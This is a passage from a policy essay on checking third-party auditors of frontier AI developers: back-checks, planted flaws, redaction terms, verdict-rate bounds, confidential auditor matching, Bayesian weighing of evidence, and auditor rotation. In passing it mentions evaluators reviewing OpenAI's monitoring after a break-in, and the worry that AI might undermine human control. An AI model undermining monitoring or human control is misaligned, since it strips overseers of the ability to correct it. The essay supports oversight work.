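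If neither auditor finds anything, the investigator learns much less. Both may have checked a sound system, missed the same fault, or wanted the developer's next contract. The second auditor should therefore have different funding, evidence and tools from the first.

### Cost, secrecy and fairness

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost roughly $1,300 per plant, and they put the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. We have no comparable estimate for AI. METR's on-site work on the Hugging Face break-in took about 144 hours, so repeating a fifth of it would take about 29 hours, plus the time a new team needs to understand the systems. A full second audit would take at least another 144 hours.

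Qualified back-checkers may be harder to find than the money to pay them. The organisations that could back-check METR or Apollo Research are mostly their colleagues or competitors, who may be too lenient or too harsh. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks audited a different class of factory, so they never competed with the auditors for clients. Government testing centres or university teams could take a similar role in AI if developers gave them access. Even then, Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors over time.

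The developer usually has to help plant the flaws used in these tests, so a developer that wants a friendly auditor to pass could tip it off. Ideally a regulator or the independent committee of the developer's board would choose the flaw, tell as few staff as possible and keep a dated, sealed description of it. Whoever chooses the flaw must make sure that the flawed version never reaches customers, and must reveal the flaw before anyone acts on the audit report, or the board could delay a release because of an invented defect. Each flaw can be used only a few times before auditors start to warn one another.

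Brundage and colleagues recommend making audit procedures transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and protecting audit criteria against gaming. An investigator can largely satisfy both recommendations by publishing the general method and keeping individual test cases secret until they are retired. A board or regulator could see the full results immediately.

Auditors should agree in their contracts to unannounced tests, just as those in Gujarat knew that a fifth of their readings would be repeated. They also need to know what to check. Nearly all the audit programmes that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other fields had specific standards, but AI has few. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits in its sample were only concepts or proposals. It contrasts this with aviation, where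 outside auditors must complete prescribed training. Without a common standard, the fairest test is whether the auditor did what it reported doing. An auditor that never claimed to have tested the filter in every product shouldn't fail for missing the one where the filter was off, though its client may want to ask why the scope was so narrow.

A trial period would also help. In the first year in Gujarat, auditors' pay did not depend on their accuracy, and the regulator received only aggregated accuracy figures. The researchers then used that year's readings to show each auditor how the accuracy bonus would work. An AI regulator could likewise use the first year to find out which planted flaws competent auditors miss, and discard the unfair ones before any auditor's reputation depends on them.

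## What can be detected when evaluations are confidential

Back-checks and planted flaws require access to a developer's systems, and most other ways of checking an auditor rely on documents that the developer or the auditor can keep private. Some of that secrecy protects the public, but secrecy can also hide a weak audit. An investigator has to work out what is secret, who decided that, and what outsiders can still check.

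### What developers and evaluators keep secret

Developers withhold dangerous test questions and answers, unfixed security weaknesses, model details such as weights and training data, and trade secrets such as training methods. Anthropic says that some of this information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details about computing power, is commercially sensitive.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, gives the fullest version of the developers' case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It also warns that a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone get around it. For example, if a filter misses questions that use an unusual notation for a chemical, readers of an audit report that prints the notation would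 learn how to get past the filter. Assessors may also receive models with fewer safeguards than the public version, so a thief could steal something from the assessor that the developer would never sell. The Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect secrets before they receive any.

This is a good argument for hiding weights and working attacks, but a poor one for hiding the auditor's name, the number of tests or the developer's refusal of a request. Developers and auditors also disagree about what is "necessary". Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that independent experiments would ideally be run with access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee has.

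Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their held-back test questions secret. If a developer obtained those questions, it could train its model on them, and a good score would then show only that the model had learned the answers. But hiding the questions also makes it harder for anyone else to tell whether the questions are any good.

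An auditor could examine a developer's confidential information and publish only its conclusion. Apollo Research argues that this lends credibility to the developer's claims without exposing anything sensitive. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher writing in a personal capacity, objects that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor's one-line opinion refers to accounting rules that readers can look up. Without such rules, readers of a one-line opinion on an AI model have to trust the auditor's method as well as its honesty.

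### Who controls publication

METR did all of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right to reveal its findings to anyone outside the companies. Evaluators have since gained more rights, but they still have to negotiate them with each developer.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies still wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, though one of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have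 progressed by 8 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The sources were anonymous and the talks were moving quickly, so the terms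 the parties later announced are better evidence of what evaluators may publish.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the terms Anthropic announced a week after those talks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about the evaluator's own restrictions. The table compares these terms with four others.

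| Engagement | What the developer controls | What the auditor may disclose about it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information; the auditors agreed to publish only a broad summary | Nothing about redactions independently | CNA |
| METR on the speed-up of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on the missing material | METR |
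| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Limited redactions, e.g. customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | The nature of each redaction, and whether METR thinks it justified | CNA; UA.News |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Permission to publish | — | UA.News |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction of non-public information; no publication of results on models used only internally | Requests for access that OpenAI refused, and any meaningful effect of restrictions on the conclusions | Transluce |
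| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions | Mowshowitz |

A developer can grant "editorial control" and still decide which evidence readers see. For example, Transluce controls its report on OpenAI but can't publish what it learns about an internal-only model. If the worst result concerns that model, the report could omit it and still be accurate.

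### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An investigator who can't see a document may still learn about it from staff. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's and Wang's accounts. Balesni said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he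 denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had previously needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes another statement, in which OpenAI said its investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

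Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they haven't seen it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz strongly criticizes OpenAI but accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for not saying more. He also highlights the letter's request that OpenAI clearly set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

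Clear rules would help even if every dismissal was justified. Without them, an employee who knows that an auditor missed something must guess whether mentioning it is part of the job or grounds for dismissal. Many will keep quiet, so a lack of staff complaints is very weak evidence that an audit was sound.

### What secrecy removes from each method

Confidentiality first makes it harder to establish who audited whom. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six confidentiality levels for information, from public to internally siloed. The policy covers funding and METR's relationships with developers as well as access to models. METR's public list could therefore be accurate but omit engagements. Some developers also don't name their evaluators.

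When evaluations are confidential, overlap analysis has no total number of engagements to compare an auditor's matches with. Developers may also keep incidents private, in which case matches are missing too.

Text comparison needs complete reports. OpenAI received 61 pages from METR and Redwood on its monitoring system, while the public got a summary. Redaction can also make honest reports look copied, because it tends to remove details particular to one developer and leave the standard passages. If two auditors' reports on one developer share a phrase, the developer may have suggested it. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI.

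Confidentiality interferes less with checks for conflicts of interest, because audit contracts don't hide tax filings, investors' announcements or most employment histories. The contracts can hide the terms of the audit, including who may end it. Transluce chose to publish that it takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

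Outsiders can repeat some tests of a released model, but they can't repeat tests of a model they can't use. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that matching the original model version and procedure is often difficult, even with the developer's help. One advantage of OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is that Transluce's public findings will all concern models that others can test.

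An inspector may be unable to see an auditor's working papers even when the auditor wants to help. The METR and Redwood researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", so an inspector who visited METR might find few of the original notes there. To check the work, the inspector would need OpenAI to keep the files and provide access to them.

Confidentiality least weakens tests that plant a flaw for the auditor to find, because whoever runs the test already works inside the developer. The public still has to trust that person's account of whether the auditor found the flaw.

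### Verdict rates with missing engagements

Suppose an auditor has 12 public engagements, and nine of them ended without an adverse finding. It appears to give clean verdicts 75% of the time. If it also had eight undisclosed engagements, its true rate could be anywhere from 45% (9 of 20), if all eight ended in adverse findings, to 85% (17 of 20), if all eight were clean.

In general, with n public engagements, c of them clean, and m undisclosed ones, the true clean rate r must satisfy:

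c / (n + m) ≤ r ≤ (c + m) / (n + m)

The gap between the limits is m / (n + m), the undisclosed share of all engagements. It doesn't depend on the published verdicts.

| Undisclosed engagements | Lowest possible clean rate | Highest possible clean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 64% | 79% |
| 8 | 45% | 85% |
| 28 | 23% | 93% |

These limits can make it impossible to rank two auditors. If a second auditor publishes all 20 of its verdicts and 13 are clean, its rate of clean verdicts is exactly 65%. The first auditor could be more lenient or stricter than the second, although its published rate of 75% makes it look more lenient.

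Developers have a reason to publish clean reports more readily than adverse ones, so treating the published verdicts as a random sample would give a narrower but possibly biased range. Suppose developers allow publication of 75% of clean reports and 37.5% of adverse ones. An auditor with 12 clean and eight adverse reports would publish nine clean and three adverse. Its published reports would be 75% clean, although only 60% of all its reports were.

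In the extreme case, developers suppress every adverse report, and even the strictest auditor's public record contains only clean verdicts. An investigator who relied on that record would wrongly accuse the auditor of rubber-stamping. Investigators should therefore find out who decides what an auditor publishes before counting a run of clean verdicts against it.

### A ban on serving two developers at once

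The proposed ban on evaluators working at two companies at once would make it harder for them to carry secrets between the companies, but it would also remove some of the best evidence about auditors.

Suppose auditor A makes adverse findings on one of ten claims at developer X, while auditor B makes them on four of ten at developer Y. Either A is more lenient or X is safer, and these figures can't show which. If both auditors examine the same ten claims at each developer, the explanations come apart:

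| Explanation | A at X | A at Y | B at X | B at Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is more lenient | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| X is safer | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A ban would leave only the first and last columns, which are identical in both rows. Auditors could swap clients a year later, but by then the models and safeguards would have changed, so a different verdict might be correct.

Overlap analysis would also be less useful. Every auditor would have exactly one embedded client at a time, so counting clients couldn't identify the auditors that several developers rely on, and each auditor would depend more on its client's goodwill.

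METR's Frontier Risk Report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR, describes a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages on all four. The private reports could be even more useful to an inspector than the public one, because the inspector could check whether METR applied the same standard to each company. Another benefit of working with several developers, Apollo Research argues, is that outside evaluators can pool expertise that a single company has little commercial reason to build.

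Reuters' description could mean a bar on individuals or on whole organisations. A bar on individuals would do less damage, because METR could still send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, then have a third person compare their verdicts without seeing the trade secrets behind them. METR signed with OpenAI a month after it began its embedded work at Anthropic, so neither company seems to have barred the whole organisation.

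### Announcing the work and explaining the redactions

The simplest partial remedy is to publish that an engagement took place but not its content, which gives the investigator m in the formula. An auditor could also publish its total number of clean verdicts, which would give the exact rate without revealing any single result. If the auditor has only one or two secret clients, however, readers might be able to work out who received the adverse findings. Announcing an engagement can also reveal that an unreleased model exists, so a delay of a few months may be reasonable.

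Announcing the work before it starts is even better, because outsiders can then tell if a report is missing. Transluce, for example, published its terms in November for a six-week pilot starting in early December. An auditor that announces only finished work can leave an awkward engagement unreported without outsiders noticing.

A redaction statement is the auditor's account of what the developer removed and whether it mattered. METR has written several that differ a lot. When someone asked about METR's GPT-5 report in an online forum, Lucas Sato listed the removed material, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", and said that none of it affected the conclusions. In one of its two November reviews of Anthropic, METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. The other, the heavily redacted assessment of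 the speed of Anthropic's research, included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives figures that show how much an outsider can still check. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR said its estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A reader can see that the figures are close and why they differ, but can't repeat the calculation. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

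ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. Under the new embedded terms, METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified. This would be more useful than a bare list of redactions because METR, unlike readers, has seen the hidden material.

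A captured auditor can call every redaction reasonable, so an investigator should give more weight to a redaction statement that embarrasses the developer than to one that reassures readers. Redaction statements also don't cover what the auditor chose to leave out. METR and Redwood said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed from the Hugging Face report. But they also said their fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. An inspector would need the early drafts to see how much that fear changed the report.

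### Inspectors, staff reports and subpoenas

An inspector with confidential access can compare the complete report with the public one. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee can see whether a redaction protects a security secret or only OpenAI's reputation. But it sees Transluce's work for only one developer, so it can't tell whether Transluce copies its reports or is gentler with other clients.

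A regulator with complete reports from several developers could apply almost every method. It could publish the number of reports it compared, the number that raised concerns, and whether it agreed with the redactions, while keeping the evidence secret. Readers would then have to trust the regulator instead of the auditor. This is an improvement if the regulator doesn't depend on developers for money or access, but it doesn't answer Cotra's objection to opaque judgment.

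Staff can reveal things that no document contains, such as an instruction to keep a bad result out of the auditor's sample. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is more restrictive. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to complain about how OpenAI handles the assessment would therefore risk exposure from the start.

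Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which keeps Apollo from reporting rumours as fact. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain Apollo's conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

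A protected reporting channel should lead to someone outside both the developer and the auditor, because the complaint may be about the auditor. Its rules should state which confidential facts a person may pass on. California's AB 1405 will add a way to report misconduct by registered auditors. A single report can be wrong or malicious, so the recipient should use it to decide which logs and drafts to request.

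Authorities can also compel answers. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was expected to examine METR in its investigation of AI companies. The FTC has confirmed only that it sent demands for information to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios, citing an unnamed source, reported that demands to third-party organisations would follow. It is therefore plausible that the FTC will question METR, but these reports don't confirm that it has. METR holds records on several of the companies under investigation, so its inclusion in the inquiry would not be evidence of wrongdoing by METR.

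If the FTC did obtain an auditor's drafts and a developer's redaction requests, it could compare the two sides' records, which no journalist can do. But its questions concern harm to consumers, so it may never examine whether an audit was thorough. It also may not publish what it finds. Frequent demands for such records could lead developers to share less material with auditors, and auditors to keep fewer candid notes.

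### Matching auditors without revealing their names

Developers that refuse to publish their auditors' names might still let someone count the auditors they share. The easiest way is to give the names in confidence to a trusted organization. If the developers don't trust any organization with the names, they can submit codes instead.

An ordinary hash doesn't keep an auditor's name secret. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and the same name always produces the same string. Nobody can feasibly run the function backwards, but if there are only 50 plausible auditors, anyone with the list of hashes can hash all 50 names in well under a second and look for matches. Even a list of a million companies would take a computer only seconds. Hashes hide long random passwords well because there are too many possibilities to try.

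A keyed code adds a secret. The developers agree on a random key that the counting body doesn't have, and the scheme works as follows:

1. Everyone uses the same permanent identifier for each auditor, so that Pattern Labs and Irregular don't become two firms.
2. Each developer combines the key with the identifier of each of its auditors and calculates a code.
3. The developers send the codes, without names, to the counting body.
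4. The body counts how many developers submitted each code and publishes only the totals.

Suppose three developers submit these shortened codes:

| Developer | Codes submitted |
|---|---|
| X | 7F2, C91 |
| Y | 7F2, 3AD |
| Z | 7F2, C91 |

The body can report that one auditor serves three developers, another serves two and a third serves one. It can't test a list of names against the codes, because it doesn't know the key.

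Every developer does know the key, so if one of them obtained the complete list, it could decode it. A separate key holder can fix this with a technique called blinding. The developer converts the auditor's identifier x into an element H(x) of a mathematical group in which exponents are very hard to work out. It picks a random number r and sends H(x)^r to the key holder. The key holder raises this to its secret power k and returns H(x)^(rk). The developer then cancels r, which leaves the code:

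(H(x)^(rk))^(1/r) = H(x)^k

Two developers with the same auditor get the same code, even though each picked a different r. The key holder never sees the name, and the developer never learns k. The key holder should limit how many codes each developer can request, or a developer could obtain one for every plausible auditor. The key holder and the counting body should be independent of each other, because they can still test every name if they work together.

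The pattern of codes can also reveal an auditor's identity. METR publicly works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two companies' lists share only one code, the counting body can guess that it is METR's and then check whether Google submitted it too. Publishing only totals prevents the public from doing this, but the counting body still can.

Developers could also cheat by omitting an engagement. To catch this, the developer and the auditor could both submit a separate code for each engagement, calculated from their identifiers and an agreed engagement number. A code received from only one of them points to an omission or a clerical error. This doesn't help if both agree to hide the engagement.

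The scheme may be most useful for detecting shared subcontractors. If Meta, Google and Anthropic submitted codes for the contractors in their 2026 test incidents, they could learn whether Irregular was involved in all of them without Anthropic naming anyone.

Matching can reveal repeat engagements but not the quality of the audits. An excellent auditor and one that approves everything without checking would produce the same pattern of codes if they had the same clients. The parties could attach a verdict to each engagement code, which would give the exact clean rate for the auditor whose rate was known only to lie between 45% and 85%. If five of its eight undisclosed engagements turned out to be clean, its true rate would be 14 out of 20, or 70%. An inspector would still have to read the files to find out whether the auditor ran the tests or whether its clients were unusually safe.

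## Weighing the evidence and choosing a response

These checks usually leave an investigator with several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. The investigator then has to judge how strong the evidence is as a whole and decide what to do about the auditor.

### Combining signals

The investigator should begin by stating the suspicion precisely enough to test, for example that the auditor approves models without checking them when the developer chooses and pays it. The hypothesis should include the terms of the work because some audit firms in the Gujarat experiment were fairly accurate under one set of rules and unreliable under another.

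The investigator then estimates each signal's likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that half of all auditors that don't check would give two clients reports with the same factual error, compared with 5% of auditors that do check. The ratio is then 10. Bayes' theorem gives the effect on the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

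Suppose, using invented numbers, that the investigator initially puts the chance that the auditor doesn't check at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

1. The investigator finds the same factual error in two clients' reports. The odds rise to 10 to 19, which is a chance of 10/29, or 34%.
2. Time records show that staff spent very few hours on the work. If this is four times likelier for an auditor that doesn't check, and has no connection with the shared error, the odds rise to 40 to 19. The chance is now 68%.

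Now suppose the second signal is instead a newspaper article about the shared error. The investigator already knows about the error, and once the error has occurred, the article is equally likely whether or not the auditor checks. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance stays at 34%. Such articles may well appear four times as often about auditors that don't check, but multiplying the odds by four would count the error twice and wrongly raise the chance to 68%.

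To avoid this mistake, the investigator should estimate the second ratio only among auditors that already show the first signal. If H is the hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ are the signals:

odds(H | E₁, E₂) = odds(H) × [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H)]

Many pairs of signals overlap only partly. For example, an error and a sample size may both come from a reused template. If this overlap lowers the second signal's likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.5, adding that signal raises the chance from 34% to 44%.

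The investigator can note where each signal came from and group those with the same origin. Most press coverage of Delve, for example, goes back to DeepDelver's post, so ten such articles are barely stronger evidence than one. The final reports that Delve's clients published are a separate source, because anyone can compare them with the drafts.

The result also depends on the starting figure:

| Chance before any evidence | After a signal with ratio 10 | After another, independent signal with ratio 4 |
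|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 29% |
| 5% | 34% | 68% |
| 20% | 71% | 91% |

Nobody has measured how many frontier AI auditors fail to check, so an investigator should publish a range rather than a single figure. The likelihood ratios can be just as uncertain. If 20% of honest audits end in an adverse finding, a run of 20 clean verdicts is about 87 times as likely from an auditor that approves everything as from an honest one, and it would raise an initial 5% suspicion to 82%. If only 5% of honest audits do, the run is less than three times as likely and would raise the same suspicion to 13%.

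Direct tests usually have better-known likelihood ratios. In the earlier example of three planted flaws, each with a 70% chance of detection, missing all three has a ratio of 37, which would raise a 5% probability to 66%. Investigators who can arrange such a test should generally do so before collecting more indirect signs.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. In the example above, if the investigator had compared the two reports and found no shared error, the chance would have fallen from 5% to 2.7%. An investigator who records only incriminating results will eventually suspect every auditor, because the estimates can only rise.

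### Matching the response to the evidence

A response can be reasonable even if the auditor is probably honest, provided it does an honest auditor little harm. Let B be the benefit of the response if the auditor doesn't check, and C the harm if it does. The response is worthwhile when the chance p that the auditor doesn't check satisfies:

p > C / (B + C)

The ratios in this table are invented, but they show why mild responses need less evidence:

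| Response | Harm if the auditor does check, against benefit if it doesn't | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for working papers | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Order a back-check | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Add a second auditor | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| Disregard the approval | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Refer the auditor to an authority | 4 to 1 | 80% |

At 34%, the investigator could justify the first three responses. At 68%, a board could also disregard the approval, but a referral would need more evidence because about a third of auditors in that position would be honest.

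Asking for the auditor's working papers often settles the matter with little effort. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. An investigator can treat an auditor's refusal the same way, but should first ask whether the auditor's contract with the developer prevents it from sharing the papers, because a refusal is suspicious only if the auditor was free to share them.

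A back-check is best when the doubt is about whether the auditor did the work, because a second team can repeat the tests. If the doubt is about the auditor's judgment, repeating the tests won't help much, and a second auditor should assess the same claim starting from the evidence.

Disregarding an approval means treating the model as unaudited, which can be done without accusing the auditor of misconduct. If relying on an empty approval would be as bad as ignoring a sound one, the approval should be disregarded when the chance that it is empty exceeds 50%, but this threshold falls to 10% if relying on an empty approval would be nine times as bad. A board about to release a model with dangerous capabilities might reasonably use the lower figure.

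An approval can also go out of date even if the auditor did excellent work. Brundage and colleagues propose that each approval specify the model version, safety settings and means of deployment it covers, and that it lapse or drop to a lower grade when these change materially. A reader should therefore check whether an approval still applies before investigating the auditor.

Referral is the hardest step, partly because it may be unclear who should receive the complaint. State boards can investigate accountants, and from 2029 California will be able to remove AI auditors from its registry under AB 1405. A nonprofit evaluator elsewhere may answer to nobody except its funders and its board, and the White House Accord names no supervising authority. If an authority exists and keeps complaints confidential, a referral does less harm to an honest auditor, so less evidence can justify it.

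### The auditor's right to answer

Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record those responses, and an arbitrator would settle any remaining disputes. An auditor under investigation needs similar protection, because it may have a good explanation that outsiders couldn't guess.

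The investigator should take these steps before naming the auditor:

1. Secure copies of the reports, server logs and other records. A dishonest auditor that learns of the investigation too early could create the missing papers.
2. Send the auditor the specific claims and the evidence for them, without identifying confidential sources. "Your reports for X and Y contain the same wrong figure" is answerable, while "we have concerns about quality" isn't.
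3. Allow a reasonable time to reply, perhaps two to four weeks, unless a dangerous release is imminent.
4. Ask the developer to release the auditor from confidentiality as far as its defence requires. If the developer refuses, the auditor's silence shouldn't count against it.
5. Publish the reply with the findings, and correct any mistakes as prominently as the original claim.

The auditor's reply is also evidence, so the investigator should recalculate after receiving it. Suppose the auditor with a 68% chance of not checking produces original test records that match the developer's server logs. If an auditor that checks is 20 times as likely to produce such records as one that doesn't, the chance that this auditor doesn't check falls to about 10%. A denial without evidence changes the estimate very little, because honest and dishonest auditors would both deny the claim.

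### Rotation and long relationships

Compulsory rotation replaces auditors after a fixed number of years, whether or not anyone suspects them. Financial auditing has two versions. Under firm rotation, the company has to hire a different audit firm. Under partner rotation, it can keep the firm, but someone else must lead the audit.

Countries disagree about whether partner rotation or firm rotation works. The United States introduced partner rotation in 1978 and shortened the limit from seven years to five in 2002, after the Enron scandal (Florio, 2024, *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*). Since 2016 the European Union has also required firm rotation for listed companies, banks and insurers, with a standard limit of ten years. South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010 and then returned to partner rotation alone.

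Florio sets out the arguments for and against mandatory auditor rotation. Supporters expect a new auditor to notice problems its predecessor had stopped seeing. They also expect the departing auditor to work harder in its last year, because its successor will examine that work, and to be less afraid of losing a client it must give up anyway. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't understand the company and may miss serious errors while it learns. An auditor that must leave soon also has less reason to put effort into learning about the company.

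The evidence is almost evenly divided. Of the 128 studies from 2000 to 2022 that Florio reviewed, 43 were favourable to compulsory rotation, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. Counting studies can't settle the question, because they asked different questions in different countries. Of the 80 studies that looked only at firm rotation, 52 covered countries that had never required it. Many of these used the length of existing auditor relationships as a substitute for rotation, but a company that keeps its auditor for 20 years by choice may differ in many ways from one that changes often.

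Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang found harm from long relationships between auditors and their clients. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reports their conclusion that the American rules on partner rotation "did not eliminate the negative effect of long auditor tenure on audit quality". Florio lists their study among those that used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment, since Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor. This makes the comparison more convincing than one between companies that chose to stay with their auditor and companies that chose to leave, though Andersen's clients may not have been typical.

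*Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, by contrast, found no evidence that audit quality changed as the same auditor and client stayed together longer. It also found that auditors and clients who would stay together for a long time already differed from other pairs at the start, in ways related to audit quality. Some of the apparent effects of long relationships in other studies may therefore come from the kinds of companies that have them.

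*Mandatory Audit Rotation*, an international study, concludes that audit markets appear to improve on average after countries adopt rotation rules. But it finds lower audit quality in the year before and the year after a change of auditor. The drop in the final year is evidence against rotation supporters' claim that departing auditors work harder. The study suggests detailed handover files, or having two people review the work in a new auditor's first year.

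If frontier AI followed the same pattern, the length of an auditor's term would matter a great deal. An auditor with a three-year term would spend two of those years next to a change of auditor, while one with a ten-year term would spend two years out of ten. The comparison is rough because developers replace models far more often than companies change their accounting systems, and some of what an auditor learns about a developer will be out of date within a year.

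The small number of experts makes firm rotation even harder. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and that the main organisations had only a few hundred people between them. Auditors also specialise, so a developer that had to replace Apollo might find other auditors but none with the same skills. If five auditors and five developers changed partners every three years, each auditor would work for every developer within 15 years, so auditors could still hope for future work.

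For now, a better option may be to keep a specialist auditor for longer and have another organisation repeat a random part of its work each year. This preserves the auditor's knowledge and provides the fresh look that supporters of rotation want. Changing the lead auditor is also worthwhile because it costs little, but Singer and Zhang's result is a reason not to rely on it alone.

### Inspecting and accrediting auditors

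Even with rotation, the developer can choose a lenient successor. Another approach is to make leniency riskier for the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and inspect auditors' work, for example by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. It could fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. To prevent capture of the inspectors, many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members.

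The case of BF Borgers is a good reason to doubt that inspection would be enough. The PCAOB's 2021 inspection found serious problems, but the firm kept working until the SEC banned it in May 2024. An AI developer can release several models in that time. Supporters can reply that the inspections did find the problem and the delay came afterwards. A new body could automatically bar an auditor that fails most of its inspected work from taking new clients until it has answered the findings. Canada's regulator imposed a similar ban on BF Borgers, although late. Inspection would also need some of the same scarce experts as auditing, so it would probably have to start with a few audits a year.

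Accreditation would check auditors before they start work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic qualification with endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, and extra training for academics who already have the technical skills. Desai wants minimum qualifications and independent quality review, and says auditors should disclose commercial relationships before starting work. Patrick Sullivan, a vice president at the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules for auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

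Executives at audit firms have an interest in requirements that their firms can already meet. A costly qualification could keep out small nonprofits that know much more about frontier models. Accreditation also shows only that an auditor was able to do good work at the time of its assessment. Accorp had been through peer review, but that didn't settle whether it tested the controls of Delve's clients.

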